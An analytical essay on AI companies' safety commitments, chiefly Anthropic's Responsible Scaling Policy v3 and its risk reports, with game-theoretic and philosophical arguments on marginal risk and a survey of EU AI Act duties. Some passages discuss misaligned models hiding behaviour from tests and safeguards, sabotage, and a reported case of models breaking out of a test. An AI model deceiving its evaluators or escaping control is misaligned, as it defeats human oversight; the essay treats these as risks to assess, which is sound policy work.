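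In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes promises that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of these promises are to delay development and deployment if necessary, but both concern only "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research would not trigger either promise.

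In the simplest case, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it has one. This keeps part of the old promise for when Anthropic can't use a rival's model as an excuse. But the new promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If it were four months ahead and needed six months to make its models safe, it could resume after four.

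Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that its risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed their protection before continuing. If all attackers can switch models, filters lower the risk only when the last developer adds one, so this promise applies when Anthropic's safeguards would do the most good.

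The promise suits accidents less well, because with accidents the first developer to adopt the safeguards does about two-thirds as much good as the last, and Anthropic does not promise to go first. Several dangers in the automated research row, such as a model with dangerous goals, look more like accidents than like misuse by people who can switch models.

If all five developers adopted this commitment once they were all safe, none could relax its safety practices without breaking it. If they adopted it while none of them was safe, it would require nothing of them, and a single reckless company would release the other four from it. So the commitment could help preserve good practice across an industry, but something else would have to establish that practice first.

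The remaining commitment applies at any level of capability. If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are safe, so without that evidence these promises leave it free to continue. Two developers with this policy could both be careful and still not be bound by it, because neither had good evidence about the other. OpenAI may also lack information about its rivals, but its clause lets it lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival is reckless, so if it can't find out, the safeguards stay.

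### The ratings in the two reports

Anthropic's February report mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The 186-page August report covers its models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a stronger model, Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally.

| Threat | February rating | Rating in or after the August report |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
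| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, including a correction to February's rating |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Apparently still low |

Anthropic defines two levels of risk, but its February summary gives only one rating for each threat. In the detailed sections, Anthropic considered both marginal and absolute risk and gave them the same rating each time. The August report also covers both measures, which thezvi welcomes, but news and blog accounts of it again quote a single rating per threat.

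#### Misaligned models

For this threat, Anthropic said in April that the risk from Claude Mythos Preview was very low but higher than for earlier models. In August the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

According to thezvi's account, Anthropic now divides the risk into harm from misalignment it knows about, from unknown misalignment that is pervasive (so that tests would probably reveal it), and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind k, it considers three factors:

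Risk = Σ (probability of k) × (expected harm if k occurs) × (share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent)

Anthropic doesn't put numbers on these. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and, with less confidence, that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. It adds that safeguards would probably catch much of the harm. These claims would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. It separately gave a "low" rating to the risk that somebody deliberately builds dangerous goals into a model, and thezvi points out that the overall rating could hardly be lower than that.

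Multiplying the factors makes the risk estimate too low if they fail together. Anthropic thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi disagrees, because misalignment that tests missed would probably get past the safeguards too. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of such misalignment is 1% and that safeguards prevent half the harm. If they prevent none, the estimated risk from this misalignment doubles, which might not change the rating. The error would matter much more if the models were also better at hiding their behaviour than Anthropic believes. The 1% would then be too low as well, and Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail.

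None of Anthropic's eight main claims in this section compares its models with another developer's, so the argument is about residual risk. It can support both the marginal and the absolute rating only while the risks are small.

Anthropic defines even the harm relative to a baseline. In February, it was mainly worried about sabotage that would cause a very large increase in the likelihood of some later catastrophe, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more. A 50% increase would add half a percentage point if the likelihood was initially 1%, and 5 points if it was 10%. The same act of sabotage therefore does more harm when everyone else has made the world more dangerous.

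#### Automated research

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document of the same name, says this rating stayed at "low". February's summary had "very low", so the rating seems to have risen one step. The post adds that Anthropic was noticeably less confident than before because its models had reached the top of its best tests. thezvi reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

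Anthropic had revised the threshold for this threat on 8 July, a week before the report's cutoff date for the models it covers. Doubled progress now means as much progress in one year as the previous trend would have produced in two. If AI help merely makes up for a slowdown with other causes, Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed. Suppose that progress without AI would have fallen to half of last year's pace, and that AI help brings it back to last year's pace. Progress is then twice what it would have been without AI, but no faster than last year. Anthropic requires a doubling in both comparisons. It reasons that the slowdown might continue to cancel out the acceleration, which is reasonable, but requiring both makes the threshold harder to reach.

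#### Weapons

The February rating for known weapons rested on a mistake. Anthropic had listed real-time filters among its protections, but The Next Web reports that they had not been running on contractors' conversations since May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. The filters had been off on these platforms for about nine months when the February report came out, and they stayed off until April 2026. The gap covered 133 million exchanges.

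As described earlier, Anthropic doubts that this raised the real-world risk much, but it changed February's rating from very low to low. The policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards it has described, usually in the next risk report, and it did so in this case. That counts in the reports' favour, but readers still had the wrong rating for six months, on the threat where Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendations for the industry are most similar.

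In February, Anthropic had already rated the risk from new weapons "low" because it judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help well-resourced teams develop them. In May, it narrowed the threshold for this risk to models that can substitute for scarce human experts. thezvi considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other scenarios.

### What METR concluded

METR's main criticism of the February report was that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating for automated research, though the rating could still be right. In assessing the report, METR also used unpublished evidence from its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, Anthropic had shared five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review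 of the automated research section and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the February report.

METR had still more access for the August report, including a private version and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's obligations depend on thresholds as well as ratings, and a model can cross a threshold while its risk is still low.

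The review of the misalignment section had much weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions. Under the policy's rules for a full external review, Anthropic may protect confidential information but can't otherwise restrict what reviewers publish, so this review would not have qualified. METR expects different terms in future. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarizes METR's position in October as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

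METR's agreement about the July models concerns the danger from Anthropic's own systems. To check a claim about marginal risk, a reviewer would also need internal information from Anthropic's competitors. METR might eventually get this, since OpenAI has also invited METR to assess OpenAI's safeguards, but confidentiality agreements could prevent METR from publishing a comparison.

### The dispute over version 3

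Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made its original promises, argued for the change. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were a mistake and ambitious goals are a better strategy. Anthropic makes a similar case in the policy. It found that listing the safeguards for future models in advance was too rigid, and it hopes public goals will push its staff to do difficult work that commercial priorities would otherwise crowd out. Anthropic met its jailbreak goal early, which is a small piece of evidence that this can work, although it graded the result itself.

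The history of the old promise also gives Karnofsky some support. In May 2025, the month it first deployed a model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk, because large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak. That may well be right, but a promise to meet a standard is worth less if the company can lower the standard when it has to meet it.

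thezvi, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz signs his posts, draws nearly the opposite lesson from changes like these. He accepts that a company may sometimes relax its rules for good reasons, but he thinks it should need much better reasons than companies now do, especially just before a release. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect Anthropic to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would also expect the company to treat an obviously dangerous model as dangerous even if it fell short of the threshold. On this view, people have to trust Anthropic's judgement whichever version of the policy is in force.

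thezvi's main charge is that Anthropic broke promises other people had relied on. He gives it credit for admitting this in advance, but he thinks breaking them has made future agreements harder, both between developers and with governments. That is a serious problem for a policy whose more ambitious half is a set of recommendations to the whole industry. He also credits the earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with influencing laws in California and New York. If one company's firm promise helped bring these about, its value went beyond reducing Anthropic's own risk, and other companies may now copy the withdrawal.

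Karnofsky could reply that they copied the practice of having a framework, which Anthropic hasn't given up. In a follow-up post under the same title, thezvi grants that what a company does alone can legitimately differ from what it wants everyone to be required to do. The disagreement is about how far a company may let the two differ while asking others to trust it.

In a GovAI brief published four months before version 3, Williams and colleagues criticised the competitor clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which Anthropic justified by saying that its own contribution to the risk would be small. They doubted that any company could know enough about its rivals to establish this, and they argued that it would often be false for models that might escape human control. Both objections also apply to the marginal argument in version 3. Anthropic has answered the first only in part, by admitting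 that it will often lack the information. The second makes the argument weakest for misaligned models, but Anthropic has no separate rule for them, so it could in principle use the argument for them as readily as for weapons.

Some of GovAI's concerns seem to have less force now. Anthropic must publish its comparisons with competitors and explain how it used them, and it needs approval from people outside its management for important decisions. These protections are better than those offered by companies that build the comparison into their risk thresholds.

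The argument resumed in the autumn, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among several reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. thezvi reports that Amodei replied by pointing to decisions that required sacrifices, such as strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos. thezvi agrees that the sacrifices were substantial but suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. If Amodei is right, Anthropic can act carefully without a binding promise, but outsiders can see this only after each decision, whereas a promise is supposed to let them know beforehand.

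Anthropic may soon have to apply the new rules. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article, cites a Financial Times report from November that the company has activated part of its policy ahead of its stock market listing. The article doesn't specify which part. If it is the automated research threshold, Anthropic's latest models now count as highly capable, and its promises to delay could apply for the first time. Anthropic would then have to decide whether it has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all its nearest rivals are safe. If it has neither, Appendix A does not require it to delay.

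## Whether small added risk justifies going ahead

A company that reports a small marginal risk usually wants to conclude that it may carry on. The figure doesn't establish that by itself, even if it is accurate. Spelled out, the argument is something like this:

1. Other developers will build dangerous systems whatever we do.
2. Given that they will, our own systems add little to the chance of a catastrophe.
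3. Our presence brings benefits that outweigh the little we add.
4. So we should go ahead.

What other developers will do and how much risk one more company adds are empirical questions. The claim about benefits is only partly empirical. Whether a careful company's research makes its rivals safer is a matter of fact, but no experiment can determine how many cured diseases would justify an extra 0.1% chance of human extinction. The argument also needs an easily overlooked moral premise, that a company may treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed and do whatever then has the best expected results. Many people would reject this premise, because a getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting.

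The words "whatever we do" also matter a lot, because a company's rivals might be building dangerous systems partly because the company is building them too. The company can have excellent evidence that its rivals are building these systems but no evidence about what they would do if it stopped.

### Two companies and two stable outcomes

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to build a more powerful model. The chance of a catastrophe depends on both decisions:

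| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2% | 10% |
| A proceeds | 10% | 11% |

Each company wants to build the model but refuses to add more than 2 percentage points to the risk. If B holds back, A would add 8 points by proceeding, raising the risk from 2% to 10%, so A holds back too. If B proceeds, A would add only 1 point, raising the risk from 10% to 11%, so A proceeds too. B reasons the same way about A.

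So there are two stable outcomes under the companies' rule. If both companies are holding back, neither may start, and if both are proceeding, neither has to stop. The world faces a 2% risk in the first case and an 11% risk in the second. The companies can't use the rule to choose between these outcomes, because it judges each company's choice with the other's already settled. Absolute risk does distinguish them, because it is calculated as if both companies made the same choice. It is 2% for a company that holds back and 11% for one that proceeds.

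With a limit below 1 point, both companies would always hold back, and with a limit of 8 points or more, both would always proceed. Any limit in between leaves two stable outcomes.

In this game A always makes the world safer by holding back, so a company that cared only about safety would never proceed. A limit of 2 points makes sense only if the model's benefits are worth about 2 points of risk to the company. The argument therefore depends largely on the claim about benefits, even when the company talks mostly about its small marginal risk.

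If the benefits are worth between 1 and 8 points to each company, the companies are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each is content to hold back as long as the other does, but will proceed if it doubts that the other will hold back. If the benefits are worth between 8 and 9 points, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company proceeds regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer that neither had. Above 9 points, the companies are happy to proceed together, and only the people who bear the risk without getting the benefits have reason to object.

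In practice A has to guess what B will do. If p is the chance that B proceeds, then:

Expected added risk = 8(1 − p) + p = 8 − 7p

This is within the 2-point limit only if p is at least 6/7, or about 86%. A company with this rule therefore needs to be quite sure that its rival is reckless before going ahead. But if both companies are that sure about each other, both go ahead, and both beliefs prove correct.

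Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies might be reckless partly because they expect their competitors to be reckless. A rival's next model does belong in the baseline if it really is coming, and ignoring it would make the estimate of added risk wrong. But the baseline should include only what the rival would do if this company held back.

Suppose both companies are proceeding and B follows the 2-point rule. If A visibly stops, B's model now adds 8 points, so B has to stop as well. The risk then falls from 11% to 2%, so A's decision lowers it by 9 points rather than 1. A can't be certain that B follows such a rule. If q is the chance that B would stop too, A lowers the risk by 1 + 8q points on average by stopping. That is more than the 2 points the benefits are worth if q exceeds one in eight. To justify proceeding, A needs evidence that B is very unlikely to follow its example,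 which is much harder to get than evidence that B is currently building.

### What changes if the companies are racing

The companies in this game don't care which of them develops advanced AI first, unlike the teams in the model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

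Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams have safety s and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. However, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

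s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, they choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. Each team then has a 25% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50% if both had stayed completely safe. But they wouldn't have stayed completely safe, because a team gains more than it loses from the first small cut in safety. Mutual restraint therefore isn't stable under these conditions, unlike in the two-company game. Halving the enmity makes it stable.

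Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of a disaster when μ = 2, so that capability matters more than cutting corners:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
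| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities generally increases the risk. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing has less reason to. This is a problem for anyone who wants companies to measure their marginal risk, since companies need to know how their models compare with their rivals' to do so. However, if cutting corners helps a lot and enmity between teams is below its maximum, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. The result also concerns knowledge of capabilities, and learning that a rival has good safeguards could well have the opposite effect.

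In this model, a team can also have a respectable reason to race. Suppose it has a safety level of 0.95 and its only rival has 0.70. A good outcome is 25 percentage points more likely if the careful team wins, so it has a reason to win even if it feels no enmity. But the rival may also believe that it is the safer team. In that case both teams race, and both may cut some of the safety that was supposed to justify their winning.

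All of this assumes one winner, one decision about safety and no danger from the losers. These assumptions fit a race to automate AI research better than they fit chatbot misuse, where several companies sell comparable products at the same time.

### The careless virus laboratories

The critic who complained about "baby steps towards catastrophe" compares AI developers with laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. Suppose your laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. You then discover that another laboratory is just as careless. The critic thinks this obviously doesn't make your conduct acceptable.

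That seems right, but the marginal measure leads to the same conclusion. If the accidents are independent, your laboratory adds 1 percentage point of risk per month when it is alone and 0.99 percentage points when the other one exists. Your marginal risk would fall by half only if there were 69 other laboratories, all equally careless. So the example is a good reply to anyone who thinks other people's recklessness always shrinks one's own marginal risk, but it doesn't show that the measure makes recklessness acceptable in a case like this.

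A developer's marginal risk disappears only if the dangers it creates overlap with those others create. If two laboratories publish instructions for making the same virus, the second publication adds little risk, and intuitions about the case are less clear. I suspect most people would still blame both laboratories, but they might not think the second could save anyone by taking its page down.

The critic also argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, one company's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total, and a tenth of an unacceptable risk is still unacceptable. This holds roughly when the risks are small and independent, but the critic concedes that it can fail. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, any such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe, and the first one built determines the outcome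 for everyone. The risk is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds 2.9 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

The critic also complains that marginal reasoning is uncooperative. In the critic's view, developers ought to agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks, but instead each one points to the others to justify going ahead. A company could accept this as a criticism of the industry and still need to know what to do while there is no agreement.

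### What a cautious company's exit would change

As in the earlier example of independent accidents, a careful company can do net harm by leaving if its presence was making its rivals even slightly safer. Some of its staff, chips and customers would also go to less careful companies.

Amodei made this kind of case in his reply to Nathan Calvin. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises standards elsewhere by showing that responsible development is possible, and he says this works far better from the frontier. He gives the example that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime it gave them to selected partners for cyber defence. He thinks the delay probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's several-month lead.

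A company without a frontier model couldn't have done that. But the example also counts against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, because Anthropic held a product back for months and remained one of the leaders.

The race-to-the-top argument could justify staying at the frontier at almost any level of danger, since a company's influence depends on being there. The argument is also hard to test. A company can see a rival adopt one of its safeguards, but it can't easily see how much the competition has sped up the rival's work.

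A company could also slow down without leaving the industry. It could keep selling its existing models while it delays the next one, or move staff from building models to making them safe. Continuing at full speed looks better compared with leaving than compared with these options. A defender of continuing could answer that the evidence of danger may stay ambiguous for years, and that a company that slows down without being able to prove its case will seem to be raising a false alarm. That may be true, but it is a claim about how others would respond (the q of the two-company game), and a company that relies on it should present its evidence.

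### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Philosophers have debated this kind of excuse for decades. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay first published in English in 1975, Glover (2003) considers a scientist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job. If that is a good excuse, a hired killer can use it too. Yet Glover thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

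Glover starts with harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit steals one plate, so each has plainly harmed somebody. To avoid this, they come back the next week and each take one bean from every plate. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm is responsible for a hundredth of it.

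Risk is also a matter of degree, so a company can't treat a small addition as zero. Adding 0.01 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people adds 800,000 expected deaths. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, makes the general point that a tiny risk may be negligible if the harm is minor but not if it is catastrophic.

Glover treats all-or-nothing cases differently. If a candidate has already lost by a thousand votes, one more vote doesn't change the result. An unfiltered chatbot in a market with four others is similar, at least if every attacker can switch to one of those, so his bean principle gives the company no reason to filter it.

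Glover doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, which is more or less what absolute risk measures. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he notes that a full description of an act includes what other people are going to do. Asking what would happen if everybody proceeded in cases where others would proceed anyway therefore gives the same answer as looking at the consequences of the individual act. Leaving out the others' behaviour can lead to disastrous choices. A state that disarms because universal disarmament would be good may be destroyed if it is the only one to do so. The same objection would apply to a company that stopped solely because its absolute risk was high.

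Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses a job developing weapons can do useful research instead, can campaign against the weapons without seeming hypocritical, and may make such work slightly less respectable. These effects can build on themselves, as in a run on a currency. Glover admits that they won't always be enough to justify refusing. People would notice if somebody like Bertrand Russell refused. But an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do better to accept.

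A frontier developer is much more like Russell. If one stopped and explained why, every rival and many governments would pay attention. A calculation of marginal risk that assumes rivals would behave the same either way leaves out the effects that Glover thinks could defeat the excuse.

A company might also stop because it doesn't want to be the one that causes the harm, even if the harm will happen anyway. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by the principle but rejects it, since they may be keeping their hands clean in a way that leaves other people worse off.

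#### Shares and triggers

Kagan describes *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) as a reaction to "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One idea Parfit attacks is that each member of a group is responsible for an equal share of what the group does. In an example Kagan takes from him, five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person did well to join in rather than save someone else who was dying. But the fifth person's help saved nobody, and the person they could have saved died.

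The same objection applies to using Shapley values to decide whether to leave the industry, as the earlier switching example with five unguarded companies showed.

Parfit also considers whether a group can have duties that none of its members has alone. The five unguarded companies together create the whole 10% risk, so as a group they ought to install filters. Kagan is not sure what this requires of each member, especially if a member's own duties conflict with the group's. For a company that adds no marginal risk, a group duty is probably a reason to seek an agreement, but less clearly a reason to act without one.

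Kagan's own solution is that most acts which seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 causes 25 more chickens to suffer. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should therefore expect to harm one chicken on average, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

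For a company deciding whether to add a filter, the equivalent is the chance that all its rivals already have one. In the switching example, a perfect filter prevents the full 10 points of risk if the other four companies all have filters, and none otherwise. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of having a filter, the company's own filter prevents 0.6 points on average. If the chance is 80%, it prevents 4.1. A company that reported zero benefit because at least one rival probably had no filter would be making the customer's mistake.

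Kagan allows an exception for a customer who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. That customer also knows that the 67th purchase triggers nothing, so on Kagan's view the expected harm is zero. A company with proof that a rival's equally capable model is unguarded would be in the same position. But Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can usually know this much about one another, so the exception should rarely apply unless the rival's model is open-weight.

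Philosophers disagree about whether Kagan's solution covers every case. Mark Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (2018) argues against it. Kagan's solution could fail if the butcher routinely throws away unsold chickens and reorders from habit, because the chance that one purchase matters could then be far below one in 25. A company therefore can't assume that its expected effect equals its share of the total. It has to estimate the effect, which may be very small.

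Philosophers also disagree about steps too small to perceive. Kagan imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly increases the current too little for the victim to feel. He argues that this can't be true of every switch. The victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, so the report must change somewhere, and any switch might be the one that changes it. Julia Nefsky questions whether there is always a precise fact about which steps are harmful. Nye, writing about ecological footprints, thinks an approach based on expected consequences can deal with her concern.

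OpenAI's competitor clause raises a similar problem, because it permits changes that don't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. Ten companies could each make a change that seems too small to be meaningful, while the combined increase plainly is meaningful, and there may be no fact about whose change crossed the line. A company can count its own addition in percentage points without settling this, because probabilities add up whether or not anyone considers the individual steps meaningful.

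Nefsky observes that there are two ways to respond to the claim that an individual act makes no difference. One can deny it, as Kagan does, or accept it and look for some other reason to act. If a company adds only a small risk, Kagan's answer applies, and the company has to weigh the expected harm against the benefits. If it adds no risk, only a different kind of reason could require it to stop, such as a duty not to take part in what the industry is doing.

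### Attempts to hold back together

In the two-company game, both companies can be better off at 2% than at 11%, but neither reaches 2% by applying its rule to the other's current behaviour. Two appeals from 2026, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, can be read as attempts to move the industry from the dangerous outcome to the safer one. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

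Inspection is a sensible place to start because each company needs some assurance that the other is holding back. How much assurance it needs depends on how much it values the benefits. If A will accept at most 2 points of added risk, it holds back when it sees more than a 14% chance that B will too. If A would accept up to 7 points, it would need to be more than 86% sure.

By late November, most of the visible progress was on inspection. OpenAI had named the four organisations that would assess its safeguards, and Amodei had published a second essay with principles for legislation. But Altman and Greg Brockman still complained that they didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI's September pause is weak evidence about whether companies follow each other's example, because OpenAI paused to do its own safety and security work, which rivals could regard as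 OpenAI's problem.

Neither company appears to have promised publicly to stop if the other does. Anthropic has promised to match its rivals, but only once they are all demonstrably safe.

Calvin also cited Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals as a reason to doubt its intentions. Amodei replied that such deals were ordinary business and came before his call for restraint. He was less comfortable with another item on Calvin's list, Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The company had made it after a White House accord on AI, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. If both leading companies believed that comment, they would be much closer to the teams in Armstrong's model than to companies A and B. Each would have a reason to cut corners even while the other held back, so assurance alone wouldn't be enough and they would need an enforceable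 agreement.

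## What AI laws assess: the single developer or the sector

A law can bind every developer at once, so it could limit the total risk as well as each company's share of it. The frontier AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois don't limit the total. Each requires a developer to assess its own models. They differ in the baseline they set, in how much competitors' conduct counts, and in what the authorities do with the results.

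### The European Union's "systemic" risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that people build on a model. "Systemic" therefore describes how far the harm from a model could spread, not whether several companies' models contribute to it.

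The Act also classifies models one at a time. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and that the European Commission can designate others.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal) requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" that may stem from general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The duty falls on each provider, and the EU's guidance on how to fulfil it consistently concerns the provider's own models, although "at Union level" might suggest a duty to assess every model in the EU together. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) refers throughout to risks "stemming from the model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,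 describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act.

A company that signs the Code has to assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. For each, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It then explains why these tiers keep each risk and the "overall systemic risk" acceptable, with a margin for error. "Overall" here means all the risks from that model. If the company judges them unacceptable, it must improve its safeguards or restrict the model before going ahead. The Code thus limits residual risk to a level that the company proposes.

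The Code is less clear about baselines. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in the risk from weapons, but doesn't specify whether to compare a model with web search or with a rival's chatbot. The Act's definition of systemic risk might contain a moving baseline. The risk has to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a danger could arguably stop being systemic once ordinary models pose it too. The Code prevents this for the four listed dangers, because signatories must always assess them.

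### When other companies' models count in the EU

Signatories gather information about other models on the market, and an incident involving a similar model can oblige them to reassess their own. This helps address flaws that different developers' models share, because it makes reviews depend less on a company's own initiative. Anthropic carried out such a review after OpenAI's models broke out of a test.

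The Code is more permissive about theft. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The exemption is automatic, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause requires the company to announce that it is lowering its safeguards and to stay more protective than its rival. Open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a model that was the most capable in the world at its release could qualify within a year. The exemption does not cover misuse filters or other safety measures.

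The Code is much stricter when a company wants lighter duties because its model resembles an existing one. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets these conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
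3. The company knows of no difference between the two that would materially increase the risk.

The company can then skip some further scrutiny, such as giving outside evaluators a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't have to update its report every six months.

A company can't use a reckless rival's model as its reference, because the reference model must normally have passed a full assessment itself and the company must know it in detail. A model on the market before July 2025 can also qualify if there is no good reason to think its risk unacceptable. A company will usually have the detailed knowledge it needs only for its own models and for those whose weights and design it can inspect.

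The comparison still involves only two models, however many are on the market, so it can't show whether the combined risk from all of them is acceptable. Small increases in risk could also accumulate, because a model that has passed its assessment can become the reference for the next one. The capability tiers should eventually stop this, unless the company revises them.

### Whether anyone in Brussels must assess the sector

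Signatories send their reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The reports are unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. They must describe any "material changes in the systemic risk landscape" that result from the model, which is the closest the Code comes to assessing the sector. The Code's examples are technical, such as a more efficient model design or a method that makes it easier to train a model across many sites. It is not clear that a company would have to report that its release had made the industry's combined risk too high.

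A scientific panel advises the Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. The panel can issue a formal alert by simple majority, after which the Commission may demand documents, evaluate a model and request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert when it suspects that "a general-purpose AI model" poses a concrete risk, and it must identify the model's provider. This procedure would be awkward for warning that five individually acceptable models are too dangerous together.

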